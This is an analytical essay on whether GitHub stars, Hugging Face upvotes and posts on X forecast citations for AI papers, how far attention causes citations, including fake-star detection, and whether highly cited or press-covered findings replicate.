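Guandalino and colleagues counted every paper's stars on one day, 17 June 2025, and its citations when it was a year old. A paper from 1 July 2024 had 351 days to collect stars, and a paper from 1 June 2025 had 16, so the figure of 0.374 is not the correlation between early stars and later citations.

The older paper's stars and citations built up over nearly the same year, so a forecaster in July 2024 could not have used the correlation between them. The newer paper's stars came before its citations, but it had few stars. Mixing older and newer papers also distorts the ranking, because an excellent paper from June can have fewer stars than a mediocre one from the previous July. The overlap in time probably inflates the correlation and the distorted ranking probably lowers it, and we can't tell which effect is larger. Comparing stars on, say, day 14 with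 citations after one year would fix this, and the dated records make that possible. The forecasting test avoids the problem and is the better evidence, because the models received every count as it stood on the day of the forecast.

Guandalino and colleagues interpret the rise in correlation from 0.259 in 2019 to 0.374 as a sign that stars have become a more reliable proxy for later impact. That may be right, but the two groups of papers differ. The 2019 group contains only papers that some repository had linked to, while the newer group contains every AI paper from the period, including the many without a link, which have no stars and usually few citations. Adding many papers that rank low on both stars and citations can raise the correlation, even if stars track citations no better among the rest.

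A paper's star total also includes stars from other people's repositories that link to it, which can far outnumber those for the paper's own code. Suppose the maintainer of a popular reading list with 20,000 stars adds 300 papers. Each paper gains 20,000 stars, even if nobody has run its code. The star totals once claimed for min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word, raised the same question of whose stars were being counted. The forecasting models partly avoid this problem because they also use the number of stars a repository has gained since it linked to the paper. Even then, the signal may reflect a list maintainer's judgment more than use by programmers. That judgment could still be a good signal, but it is different from the practical interest that Guandalino and colleagues have in mind.

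Finally, the test uses only citation counts at one year, so it can't show whether stars predict which results hold up. It also can't capture later citations to the slow-starting papers described in the previous section.

### Fame, upkeep and working code

Other studies also found that papers with popular code tend to have more citations, but they used totals accumulated over years. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) compared stars and citations, both collected in August 2022, for NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2021. The correlation was positive and usually stronger for older papers. Over several years, people who use the code can go on to cite the paper, and people who read the paper can go on to find the code, so the correlation is little evidence that stars in the first month predict later citations.

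Software engineering papers show the same pattern. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found that papers from 2016 onwards with a repository consistently had more citations than those without, and often even more if the repository had many stars. It also found that to make a repository popular, authors have to answer questions and write detailed installation instructions, often for months or years after publication. A star count therefore partly reflects how well authors maintain their code, and most of that maintenance happens after the first week.

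*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 safety benchmarks for language models, 27 of which had a public repository. Stars per day correlated with citations per day at 0.47, though with so few repositories the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The star count correlated at 0.58 with the citation record of the paper's most cited author, so stars tracked the authors' fame at least as closely as they tracked citations to the work.

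Fame can't be the whole explanation, because in GitScholar the GitHub data improved forecasts that already included the authors' records. But stars partly reflect fame, so a paper's many stars and well-known authors together are weaker evidence than two independent signals would be.

Chu and colleagues also spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code. Only 39 percent of the benchmarks had code that worked without changes. Papers with working code had more citations per day than papers without public code. But measures of code quality, such as the score from an automatic checker, did not correlate significantly with stars or citations.

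### Hugging Face upvotes and X since 2023

Evidence on upvotes is much thinner. Du and colleagues analyzed 13,388 papers from Hugging Face's Daily Papers page. The top tenth had at least 52 upvotes, four times the median. This spread shows only that voters favored some papers over others, which would also be true if they voted for the best titles. Du and colleagues argue that it validates upvotes as a way to rank papers, but that would require comparing the ranking with an outcome such as citations, which they did not do.

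In Du and colleagues' data, papers that combine topics rarely seen together had twice as many upvotes as conventional ones. Highly novel papers have been found to gather citations slowly, so if voters notice unusual work early, upvotes might help identify papers that early citations miss. But Du and colleagues measured novelty from topic labels that a language model had assigned, which is very different from the measure in the citation study, and we don't know whether these papers later did well.

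Upvotes also depend heavily on topic. The median paper on pre-training strategies had 55 upvotes, about four times the overall median. The typical topic took eight months to reach its largest share of the page, then lost half of that share within a month. A paper with 50 upvotes may therefore be outstanding or may just have come out when its topic was popular, so a fair test would compare it with papers on the same topic from the same weeks.

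Upvotes are also harder to interpret because they compare only papers already selected for the page. Wolf and Ríos (2026), in *Who Powers Open-Source AI Research?*, count 6,524 papers there in 2025 and describe AK, who has a large following on X, as the page's main curator, along with the research community.

The GitScholar comparison's data on likes on X stop in 2019, before the boom in language models and before Elon Musk bought the platform in October 2022. Tracking discussion of research there has since become harder, according to *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025). Some researchers have moved to Bluesky, a rival network. *Are there stars in Bluesky?* (Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, 2024) examined 10,174 publications from 2024 and found that mentions on Bluesky doubled or quadrupled that November for journals such as *Nature* and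 *Science*, though X still had far more. The study covered general science journals and library and information science, so the AI community may have behaved differently.

Ortiz and Ahmed (2025) come closer to machine learning in *Analyzing Social Media Engagement of Computer Science Conferences*. They found that likes were the most common response to posts on X by 22 computer science conferences, but they did not study what happened to individual papers.

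This evidence doesn't show whether likes on X predict citations for AI papers today. The link could be stronger than in the old data because more AI researchers use the platform than in the early 2010s, or weaker because the audience has grown well beyond researchers. Even if likes do predict citations, the posts may not cause them.

### Bots and bought stars

Using any of these counts to measure attention assumes that each click came from a person, which was often false on Twitter. In the 2010 to 2019 data, nine of the ten most active accounts were bots, and they wrote about 58 percent of the tweets. Many of them posted every new paper in an arXiv category. After Guandalino and colleagues removed the 30 busiest bots, 70,000 of the 330,000 tweets were left, and 59 percent of the papers dropped out because no other account had tweeted about them.

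Bots posted about half of the 5,752 tweets that Shuai and colleagues found in 2010 and 2011. In *Tweets as impact indicators* (2014), Haustein, Bowman and colleagues warned that automated accounts make raw tweet counts misleading. They proposed classifying tweets by how much they engage with a paper, from only repeating its title to discussing its content.

A bot that tweets every paper adds one to each paper's count, which leaves their order almost unchanged but makes the number of papers that people discuss look much larger than it is. An account that promotes particular papers is a bigger problem because it changes their rank.

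Bought stars do exactly that. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, describe sellers who offer them in batches, usually of 50 or 100, groups whose members star each other's projects, and projects that hand out gifts in return for stars. He and colleagues built a tool called StarScout to look for such activity in the public record of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. The tool searches for two patterns:

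- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. StarScout ignores these accounts unless a repository has at least 50 suspected fake stars.
- **Lockstep.** Sellers have to deliver on time, so their accounts tend to act together. StarScout looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which every repository receives stars from at least half of the group within 30 days.

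It flagged 6.0 million stars, 4.9 million of them through the lockstep pattern. Either pattern can also match genuine users, such as someone who opened an account, starred a friend's project and lost interest. Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than a tenth of all stars ever received, and where in at least one month they numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's stars. That left 18,617 repositories and 3.8 million flagged stars.

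StarScout was hard to check because nobody has a list of fake stars. It found 81 percent of the repositories in a known malware campaign. Ninety percent of the repositories still flagged after the extra filter had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of ordinary ones. These results support StarScout's findings as a whole, but He and colleagues stress that the tool can't prove that a particular project bought stars.

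Most of the fakes had nothing to do with research. Judging by their names, the deleted repositories mainly posed as pirated software, cryptocurrency bots and game cheats, probably to spread malware. Among the surviving repositories that He and colleagues classified, 16.6 percent concerned AI or language models, the largest category after spam and phishing. Many of these belonged to academic papers or startups. Of the 78 suspected repositories that reached GitHub's Trending page, 25 concerned AI or language models.

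Scaling up their sample gives fewer than 300 AI repositories among those still online, compared with 444,000 in GitScholar, so fake stars are unlikely to have distorted its overall results much. They are a bigger problem for a forecaster who studies only the week's most popular projects, because buyers are trying to get into that group. Small purchases also matter more in the first week. If an honest paper has 30 stars after five days, a rival could overtake it by buying 40, and StarScout would not flag them because it excludes repositories below its threshold of 50.

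Fake stars seem to attract some real ones, but not for long. He and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent rise in a repository's real stars went with 0.36 percent more real stars the following month. A 1 percent rise in fake stars went with 0.07 percent more real stars the following month and 0.03 percent more the month after. From the third month on, the association was slightly negative. A forecaster can therefore learn something by looking again after two or three months. Issues, pull requests and comments are another check, because most of the accounts in these campaigns did little except give stars. A new repository with hundreds of stars and no questions from users deserves some suspicion.

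## Does attention itself cause citations?

Attention probably brings a paper some extra citations, but there seems to be no randomized trial measuring how many in AI. Comparisons of promoted and unpromoted AI papers find large gaps in citations. Randomized trials of posting about papers, mostly in medicine and the life sciences, usually find small gains or none.

### Three explanations

Likes, stars and citations can rise together because people share good papers and later cite them. If quality were the only reason they rose together, each post would be weak evidence from someone who had judged the paper, and readers should take a much-shared result more seriously.

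Exposure would also produce a correlation between early attention and citations. People who would otherwise have missed a paper see a post about it, and a few of them cite it. In that case the citation count reflects how many people have heard of the result, which is no evidence that it is true.

Fame may also explain why papers that get attention get cited, because well-known authors have more followers to share their papers and more colleagues who cite their work. Chu and colleagues surveyed language model safety researchers. Most of the 42 who answered agreed that an author's prominence and affiliation affect a paper's visibility, and four singled out blog posts from major labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Fame is still some evidence of quality, since researchers often earn it with good work, but a reader who already knows the authors learns nothing new from popularity that comes from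 their fame.

All three are probably at work, and a correlation alone can't show how much each contributes.

### Why later citations can't settle it

Suppose a curator picks 100 papers at random from 1,000 equally good ones and posts them. The unposted papers get 14 citations each, and the posted ones get 24 because more people see them. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that the posted papers got 71 percent more citations and may conclude that the curator has excellent judgment. The numbers would look the same if the curator had chosen better papers and the posts had no effect.

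Attention that causes citations can still be used to forecast them, but those citations don't prove that the attention went to good papers. Early citations have the same problem because of cumulative advantage, meaning that being cited makes a paper more likely to be cited again.

Researchers can test whether attention predicts an outcome that it can't easily change, such as whether a method still wins in a fair comparison. They can also promote randomly chosen papers and see whether those papers get more citations than papers that weren't promoted.

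### Papers shared by two AI influencers

Weissburg and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by matching. They collected 9,171 papers that AK had shared on X and 1,273 that Aran Komatsuzaki had shared, and looked for a similar unshared paper for each. They matched on nine variables:

- the year, the venue and whether the paper was free to read
- the number of authors
- the first author's total citations and h-index (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each)
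- the highest total citations and highest h-index among all the authors
- the topic, which a language model estimated from the title and abstract.

They found matches for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared. AK's papers had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches, or about 1.7 times as many. Komatsuzaki's had a median of 31, against 12 for their matches, or about 2.6 times as many. The influencers can't simply have been picking papers that were already popular, because they shared more than 95 percent of them before anyone had cited them.

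Weissburg and colleagues compared conference reviewers' scores to check that the two groups were equally good. They found no significant difference, but only 939 of the 7,222 unique pairs, or 13 percent, had scores.

They then used review scores to correct for differences that the matching had missed. This method, negative outcome control, needs an outcome that depends on a paper's quality but that sharing can't affect. If shared papers also do better on that outcome, researchers subtract the difference from the estimated effect. Before this correction, shared papers were more likely to be among the most cited, by 19 percentage points for the top half, 16 for the top quarter and 9 for the top tenth. The correction reduced these estimates, but all stayed above zero.

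Weissburg and colleagues concluded that sharing does least for the most cited papers, but the relative difference may be largest for them. If the two groups are equally large, a 9-point gap around an average of 10 percent means chances of about 14.5 and 5.5 percent, a ratio of 2.6, while a 19-point gap around 50 percent gives a ratio of only about 1.5.

Neither matching nor the correction can rule out that the influencers recognized papers that people would have cited anyway. Weissburg and colleagues list novelty, contribution and hype among the things they could not measure. Suppose two papers get the same review scores, but one releases a model that thousands of people want to use. A curator can see that quickly. Subtracting the difference in review scores removes this advantage only if the advantage raises review scores as much as it raises citations, which is unlikely.

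The matching variables also omit the authors' employers, and the main analysis seems to have sorted authors' records into only three bands, though finer bands gave similar results. Matched papers may also have come out months later than the shared ones, because the influencers shared papers that had just appeared on arXiv, while a matched paper only had to be free to read and from the same venue and year.

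### Posting before acceptance

Papers posted to arXiv before a conference accepts them tend to get more citations. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) compares papers posted before acceptance with those posted afterwards, using 4,392 arXiv papers from 16 leading computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016. After adjusting for venue, the highest h-index among the authors and time on arXiv, the early group had 65 percent more citations in the calendar year after the conference, with a 95 percent interval of about 41 to 94 percent.

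Feldman and colleagues stress that this result isn't causal, because authors decide when to post and may post their best work first. Their model also supports fame as an explanation, since papers whose highest author h-index was 42 or more had 2.9 times the citations of papers whose highest was 6 or less.

Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2024) adjusted for many more differences among 18,113 computer science papers from 2017 or earlier. They estimated that early posting on arXiv added 21 citations over five years, give or take 17, and that promotion on X added 44, give or take 8. The average paper had about 70. For physics papers, which averaged 19, the estimates were 4 for arXiv and 7 for X.

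The estimate for X is less reliable than it looks because the adjustments included the number of followers of everyone who had tweeted about the paper, which is zero for any paper nobody tweeted about. The model therefore separated tweeted papers from untweeted ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This left few comparable papers from which to estimate the effect.

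In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that posting a paper early has at most a small effect on whether ICLR accepts it. They also used negative outcome control, but with citations as the outcome they assumed early posting doesn't affect. If Bagchi and colleagues are right that early posting adds citations, that assumption is wrong. Researchers who use observational data have to make an assumption of this kind, and the two teams made opposite ones.

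The order of arXiv's daily lists of new papers gives cleaner evidence. Readers see the top of the list first. Some authors try to get the top place, and others land there by chance. *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009) found that astrophysics papers in first place had a median citation count 83 percent higher than papers further down. The advantage was 44 percent for papers that were first by chance, and 38 and 71 percent for such papers in two areas of theoretical particle physics. Exposure therefore seems to explain a large part of the gap, but not all of it. This evidence comes from physics before X mattered, but physicists on arXiv, like AI researchers, find papers as preprints.

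### Randomized trials of posting

Tweets and citations are often correlated in ecology. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* (Peoples, Midway and colleagues, 2016) found a correlation across 1,599 papers. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tweets cause citations. Its 11 authors, all life scientists with a Twitter following, each chose a journal in their field. Each month for ten months, a random number generator picked five recent papers from each journal. The scientist tweeted about one of them in their usual style and left the other four as controls, for a total of 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

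The tweets attracted attention. In the five journals with download data, tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the day after. Three years later, they had an average of 24.0 tweets, against 11.7 for the controls. But they had only slightly more citations, with an average of 8.6 against 8.0 in Web of Science (7 percent more) and 13.4 against 12.0 in Google Scholar (12 percent more). Neither difference was statistically significant. When each journal counted equally, the tweeted papers had slightly fewer Web of Science citations than the controls.

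A result that isn't significant may still hide a real effect. Branch and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but their p-values allow a rough estimate. For Google Scholar, the one-sided p-value of 0.157 puts the difference of 1.4 citations about 1.01 standard errors above zero, so the standard error is about 1.39. The 95 percent interval then runs from 1.3 fewer citations to 4.1 more, or from 11 percent fewer to 34 percent more relative to the control average of 12.0. The same calculation for Web of Science gives 15 percent fewer to 30 percent more.

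The experiment could therefore have missed a gain of up to about a third. A true gain of 20 percent would have reached significance only about half the time. Gains of 65 percent or more from a single tweet of this kind look very unlikely.

Branch and colleagues also reviewed earlier trials. The table adds a neurosurgery trial by Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025), in *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*

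| Field | Papers | Promotion | Citations of promoted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | The journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65 after two years, not significant |
| Thoracic surgery | 112 | Tweets from 13 accounts | 3.1 against 0.7 after one year, disputed |
| Cardiology | 694 | One tweet and a day of free access | 12 percent more, disputed |
| Headache medicine | 48 | Press releases, graphics, social media and news | 11 to 19 percent more after two years, depending on the database |
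| Life sciences | 550 | One tweet by a scientist with a following | 7 to 12 percent more after three years, not significant |
| Neurosurgery | 177 | One tweet by the publisher | 12.8 against 16.5 after four and a half years, not significant |

The thoracic surgery result is the outlier. The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), a blog about academic publishing, criticized the trial, and a week later an outside reanalysis found no citation benefit. The surgeons stand by their data. In the cardiology trial, the free access may have caused the gain, and the original analysis underestimated how much citation counts vary by chance. Another trial, *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, followed 162 papers for about a year, and the median was one citation in both groups.

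The neurosurgery trial may make promotion look worse than it is. Its interval runs from 43 percent fewer citations to 5 percent more, which seems to exclude any useful gain. But the control group probably happened to contain a few stronger papers, since promoted papers were already behind after one year and a tweet is unlikely to discourage people from citing a paper.

For *Social Media and Job Market Success*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tweeted 519 papers by new economists looking for jobs and had prominent economists repost a random half. The reposted papers got 442 percent more views than the rest, and their authors received on average one more invitation to visit a prospective employer. This shows that attention can change how professionals treat a researcher even when the work is no better, but the trial didn't measure citations.

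Two other economics studies did measure citations, using chance differences in timing instead of a trial. *Twitter and citations* (Chan, Önder and colleagues, 2023) used the day on which a website published a column about a paper. It estimated that being tweeted at least once raised a paper's citations by 16 to 25 percent, although neither figure was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. *Exploring the Role of Social Media in the Diffusion of Economic Research* (Sofer, 2024) covered 2,916 working papers that their publisher tweeted in a fixed order, so some tweets went out on busy news days or when few economists were online. Extra visibility had no clear effect on citations in the first year, but by the fourth year a typical increase (one standard deviation) added about 1.4 citations. Trials that track citations for only a year or two could miss such a delayed effect.

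### Do these results apply to AI?

The trials mostly tested small amounts of attention. In the experiment by Branch and colleagues, a tweet led to an average of 18 clicks on the paper. Even if one in twenty of those readers cited it, the paper would gain 0.9 citations, an increase of 7 to 11 percent, which is about what they observed. Vincent Traag, a specialist in citation statistics, similarly told Chemistry World that one tweet is unlikely to do much, but many people tweeting about a paper might.

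AI papers can get much more exposure than the papers in earlier studies. Weissburg and colleagues note that their two influencers have many more followers than the accounts in those studies. A popular post also leads to others, and can help a paper reach the Daily Papers page. Other tools then choose papers from that page. For example, Du and colleagues summarize only papers listed there, because they think most researchers need only the small share of arXiv papers with high impact.

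Researchers in the two fields may also use X differently. Melissa Márquez, one of the 11 life scientists, suggested in Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research 'fail to boost citations'* (2024) that scientists mainly use social media to share findings, not to discover work in their own specialty, but many AI researchers do use it to discover work. AI also has many near-duplicate papers. If two teams independently publish the same training trick in the same month, later authors may cite only the paper they saw. Attention would then determine which paper gets the citations without making the idea more influential.

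The effect could also be smaller, because AI researchers find papers through searches, reference lists and colleagues, so a useful paper that the big accounts ignore can still reach the people who need it. The effect of a post by a major AI account is probably larger than the 7 to 12 percent in the life sciences and smaller than the 1.7 to 2.6 times in the matched comparison, which includes any skill the influencers have in choosing papers.

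A curator could measure the effect of attention on citations directly by drawing up a shortlist of papers and posting a random selection of them. Branch and colleagues estimated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers, with four controls each, for a 12 percent gain in Google Scholar citations to be statistically significant. AK shared about 155 papers a month during the period that Weissburg and colleagues studied, so he could post 330 in a little over two months. Citations are spread very unevenly across AI papers, so a reliable answer might take several times as many papers, and then at least a year for citations to accumulate.

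## Are widely cited or widely covered results more likely to hold up?

Citation counts are a poor guide to which findings in psychology and economics will replicate, and findings with more press coverage may even be less likely to. In machine learning, papers that others reproduce tend to have more citations. But that evidence comes from a few hundred papers, many of which the replicators picked for their own reasons, and the citations accumulated over years rather than weeks.

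### Citations and replication in the social sciences

Comparing citations with replication requires many findings that have been retested. Three projects in the 2010s provided them by repeating experiments published in leading journals during a set period, so the replicators could not simply choose results they doubted. In psychology, 39 percent of the repeated experiments gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97 percent of the originals. The rate was 61 percent for 18 economics experiments and 62 percent for 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

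Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared the Google Scholar citations of 80 of these papers. They counted a finding as replicated if the new study found an effect in the same direction with a p-value of 0.05 or lower. By the end of 2019, the papers that did not replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that did. The yearly gap was about 16 citations, and the reported standard error implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 27. This gap is substantial, since recent papers averaged about 38 citations a year in *Science*, 44 in *Nature*, and 3 to 6 in the leading psychology journals.

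The paper contains the phrase "153 times less", which means 153 fewer citations, and the university's press release, UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated it. Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* then reported that nonreplicable papers had citations "over 150 times more often". A rough calculation shows that this can't be right. The papers in the three projects averaged 438 citations. If the two groups were equally large, a gap of 153 would mean about 515 citations for the nonreplicable papers and 362 for the replicated ones, or 1.4 times as many. A ratio of 153 to 1 would leave the replicated papers with fewer than six citations each on average, which is implausible for papers in some of the best-known journals in science.

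The yearly citation gap existed before the replications came out and didn't change significantly afterwards. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked whether people were citing the failed findings to criticize them, and found that only 12 percent of the later citations acknowledged the failure. Papers that cited failed findings were themselves cited slightly more on average (25.6 times) than papers that cited replicated ones (23.7 times).

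Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting. As support, they note that experts who bet on the replications in advance tended to doubt the papers with more citations. But their data include only published papers, so they can't test how reviewers treated rejected papers.

Raff, a machine learning researcher, reanalyzed the data a year later and found no sign that failed findings get more citations. The data he received listed 139 papers, and he couldn't work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy got from 139 to 80, even though they spent considerable time helping him. According to the methods section of their paper, they analyzed only the papers on which experts had placed bets, which meant all 39 from economics, *Nature* and *Science* but only 41 of the 100 in psychology.

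The size of the gap depends on the sample. It is largest for *Nature* and *Science*, where only eight papers failed to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that it is small and not significant in psychology alone. They report similar overall results when they use nearly all the psychology papers, but a few famous failures could still account for much of the gap.

Raff also objected to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's use of a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. With a mean of 438 citations, the standard deviation should then be about 21, but the actual variance was 504,639, a standard deviation of about 710. A plain Poisson model would therefore treat ordinary differences between papers as strong evidence. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy partly avoided this problem in their comparison of total citations by using robust standard errors, which estimate uncertainty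 from the actual spread in the data. However, one or two papers with thousands of citations could still shift the result in a sample of 80.

His remaining objection was that fields differ in how often their researchers cite one another, so pooling them can create a relationship that doesn't exist in any single field, or hide one that does. The table uses approximate paper counts from two of the projects and invented citation counts.

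| Source | Replicated | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* and *Science* | 13 papers, 400 citations each | 8 papers, 500 citations each |
| Psychology | 39 papers, 90 citations each | 61 papers, 100 citations each |
| Both together | 168 citations on average | 146 citations on average |

Failed papers are cited more in both rows, but replicated papers are cited more in the total, because *Nature* and *Science* papers have more citations and also replicated more often. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy guarded against this problem by comparing papers only within the same project. It seems to apply more to the simple regressions that Raff ran to show how unstable such comparisons are. None of those regressions found that failed papers had more citations. Raff found no significant relation with Google Scholar counts, but replicated papers had more citations when he used counts from Semantic Scholar, another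 database, even though the two sources largely agree about individual papers.

Raff then built a model of each paper's citations year by year over its first ten years. Slightly simplified, the expected number in year t is

μ(t) = exp(b + βr) × g^max(t − s, 0)

- b sets the usual citation rate for the paper's field, so the model never compares an economics paper directly with a psychology paper.
- r is 1 if the finding replicated and 0 if it failed.
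- β is the quantity of interest, and each field has its own. If β were 0.5, replicated papers would receive exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as many citations a year as failed ones.
- g is the yearly growth in citations, and is below 1 for papers that are fading.
- s is the delay in years before that growth or decline begins.

Actual counts follow a negative binomial distribution with mean μ(t), so their variance can be far larger than the mean. In psychology, economics and social science, Raff found no clear relation between replication and citations, whichever database he used. When he added medicine, he found that replicated papers in that field had more citations.

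This model explains 41 percent of the variation in the Google Scholar counts, while the best of the simple negative binomial regressions explained less than half a percent. But it can't show that the relation is zero, because with 18 economics papers and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, a moderate relation in either direction could go undetected.

A larger collection of replications also gives little support for using citations as a guide. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, analyzed 190 replication attempts from eight sources, mostly in psychology, of which 80 succeeded. Their test favored "no relation" between citations and replication by 13 to 1, although the estimated effect slightly favored well-cited papers. By that estimate, if a paper has the average 42 percent chance of replicating, a similar paper with ten times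 as many citations has about a 56 percent chance, with a plausible range of about 42 to 69 percent. If citations help at all in psychology, only very large differences in counts are likely to be informative.

Journal impact factor was no better at predicting replication. Papers in higher-impact journals were somewhat less likely to replicate, though the test was inconclusive. Dougherty and Horne also examined the statistics reported in more than 45,000 psychology and neuroscience articles, and found that the evidence in papers with over 1,000 citations was marginally weaker than in papers with ten.

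### Press coverage and surprising findings

Journalists usually cover a paper around the time it appears, so press coverage is closer to an early attention signal than total citations are. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, examined how press coverage relates to replication across 14,126 papers, nearly everything six leading psychology journals published in 20 years. Repeating that many studies would be impossible, so they trained a machine learning model on the text of 388 papers that other researchers had already tried to replicate, then used the model to estimate how likely each of the 14,126 was to replicate.

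Papers with more media attention were less likely to replicate, according to these estimates. A paper's own citations and the prestige of the author's university were unrelated to replication, but papers were more likely to replicate when their authors had more total publications and citations. Experiments were less likely to replicate than other kinds of studies.

Wu and colleagues blame media incentives, which they say often favor "counterintuitive and eye-catching results" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Papers that get more media coverage 'less likely to replicate'*). Surprising results are less likely to be true even if every researcher is honest, so a newspaper that prefers them will print more false findings. Suppose that psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, that their studies detect 80 percent of real effects, and that 5 percent of false hypotheses pass the significance test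 by chance. If half of the hypotheses are true, the studies produce 400 correct findings and 25 false ones, so 94 percent of the findings are real. If the hypotheses are surprising and only one in ten is true, the studies produce 80 correct findings and 45 false ones, so 64 percent are real.

Dougherty and Horne had ratings of how surprising the original result was for 100 psychology replications. More surprising results tended to replicate less often, but their test did not clearly favor either a relation or no relation.

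Critics doubt that Wu and colleagues' model measures replicability at all. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) rebuilt it in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* and found 37 duplicates among the 388 training papers and three papers with contradictory labels. Fixing these errors didn't make the model worse. Given one paper that replicated and one that didn't, the corrected model would score the replicated paper higher 76 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the original and 50 percent for guessing.

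The more serious problem is that the model's scores varied with features of the writing, such as the number of nouns. Papers that mentioned many named entities, such as people, places and organizations, received lower scores (correlation -0.45). If reporters also prefer papers about real people and places, papers with press coverage would tend to get lower scores even if they replicate as often as others.

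Random errors in the model would instead hide part of a real difference. Suppose that 40 percent of much-covered papers and 50 percent of the rest would replicate, and that the model correctly classifies 70 percent of replicable papers and 70 percent of nonreplicable ones. It would label 46 percent of the much-covered papers and 50 percent of the rest as replicable, shrinking the gap from ten points to four. The true relation could therefore be stronger than the estimate if the errors are random, or absent if they depend on writing style.

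Crockett, Bai and colleagues (2023) raised broader objections in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the letter, explain them in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. They argue that 388 papers are far too few to train on and that the 14,126 came from very different journals and subfields. Wu and colleagues had tested the model by training it on one subfield and applying it to another, but Kapoor and Narayanan consider this insufficient because all the training papers had been important enough for someone to try to replicate, and most came from prestigious journals. They also warn that authors could raise their scores by changing their style. Wu and colleagues replied to both letters, but Kapoor and Narayanan say the reply did not address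 the substance of their argument.

The finding about press coverage is therefore plausible but not well established. It fits the reasoning about surprising results, but it rests on estimated outcomes rather than actual replications. It also comes from psychology, where a false positive can survive for years because repeating an experiment means recruiting new participants.

### Citations after a failed replication

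A failed replication lowers a paper's citations only a little. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations before and after the failure came out. Afterwards, the papers received an estimated average of 20.8 citations a year, 14 percent fewer than the 24.1 expected from their earlier trend. The decline grew over time.

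Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that replicated, so changes in the field, such as a general loss of interest in the topic, could explain part of the decline. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) used a comparison group and found little evidence that citations adjusted after 95 psychology replications. A team including Wallrich and Röseler is studying the question with a library of more than 1,000 replications and matched control papers (*Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, 2026).

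Even if the estimate of 14 percent is right, a refuted paper keeps most of its citations, so a high total doesn't show that a result has survived testing, or even that anyone has tested it. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a suitable replication for only 24 of the 89 highly cited clinical studies that met its criteria.

### Reproduced papers in machine learning

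Citations could be more informative in machine learning because researchers often use each other's methods as baselines or build them into their own systems, so they quickly find out if a method doesn't work. They may then drop it without writing about the failure.

The largest test by one person supports a link between citations and reproducibility. Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 by writing his own code, without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 64 percent. In 2022 he applied his yearly citation model to these papers and found that the ones he had reproduced received more citations. So did papers with public code, papers with more references per page, and papers with more tables.

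In one rare pattern in the model, a paper's yearly citations multiply many times over. This pattern was significantly more common among reproduced papers in the machine learning data, but Raff did not see a comparable difference in the other sciences.

There are several reasons not to rely heavily on this result:

- **One replicator.** A failure may mean only that Raff lacked some piece of knowledge that the paper assumed. He withheld the titles of the papers when he first released the data because he feared that readers would take "not reproducible by this author" to mean "not reproducible".
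- **Papers chosen by interest.** Raff selected many of the papers because they interested him. If he tried famous papers from every area but obscure ones only when they were close to his own work, the comparison between the two groups would be unfair in a way that nobody can now correct.
- **Citations over years.** The model covers up to ten years of citations, so it doesn't show whether reproducible papers were ahead in their first month, or even their first year.
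- **Unclear causes.** A clearly written paper is easier to reproduce and easier to build on, so it may get more citations even if its claims are no more accurate. Popular methods also have more tutorials and textbook descriptions, which could help a later replicator.

Raff also tested only part of what it means for a result to hold up. He checked whether an outsider could get the reported result, not whether the method beats a well-tuned rival. The next section covers controlled comparisons of that kind for proposed changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models.

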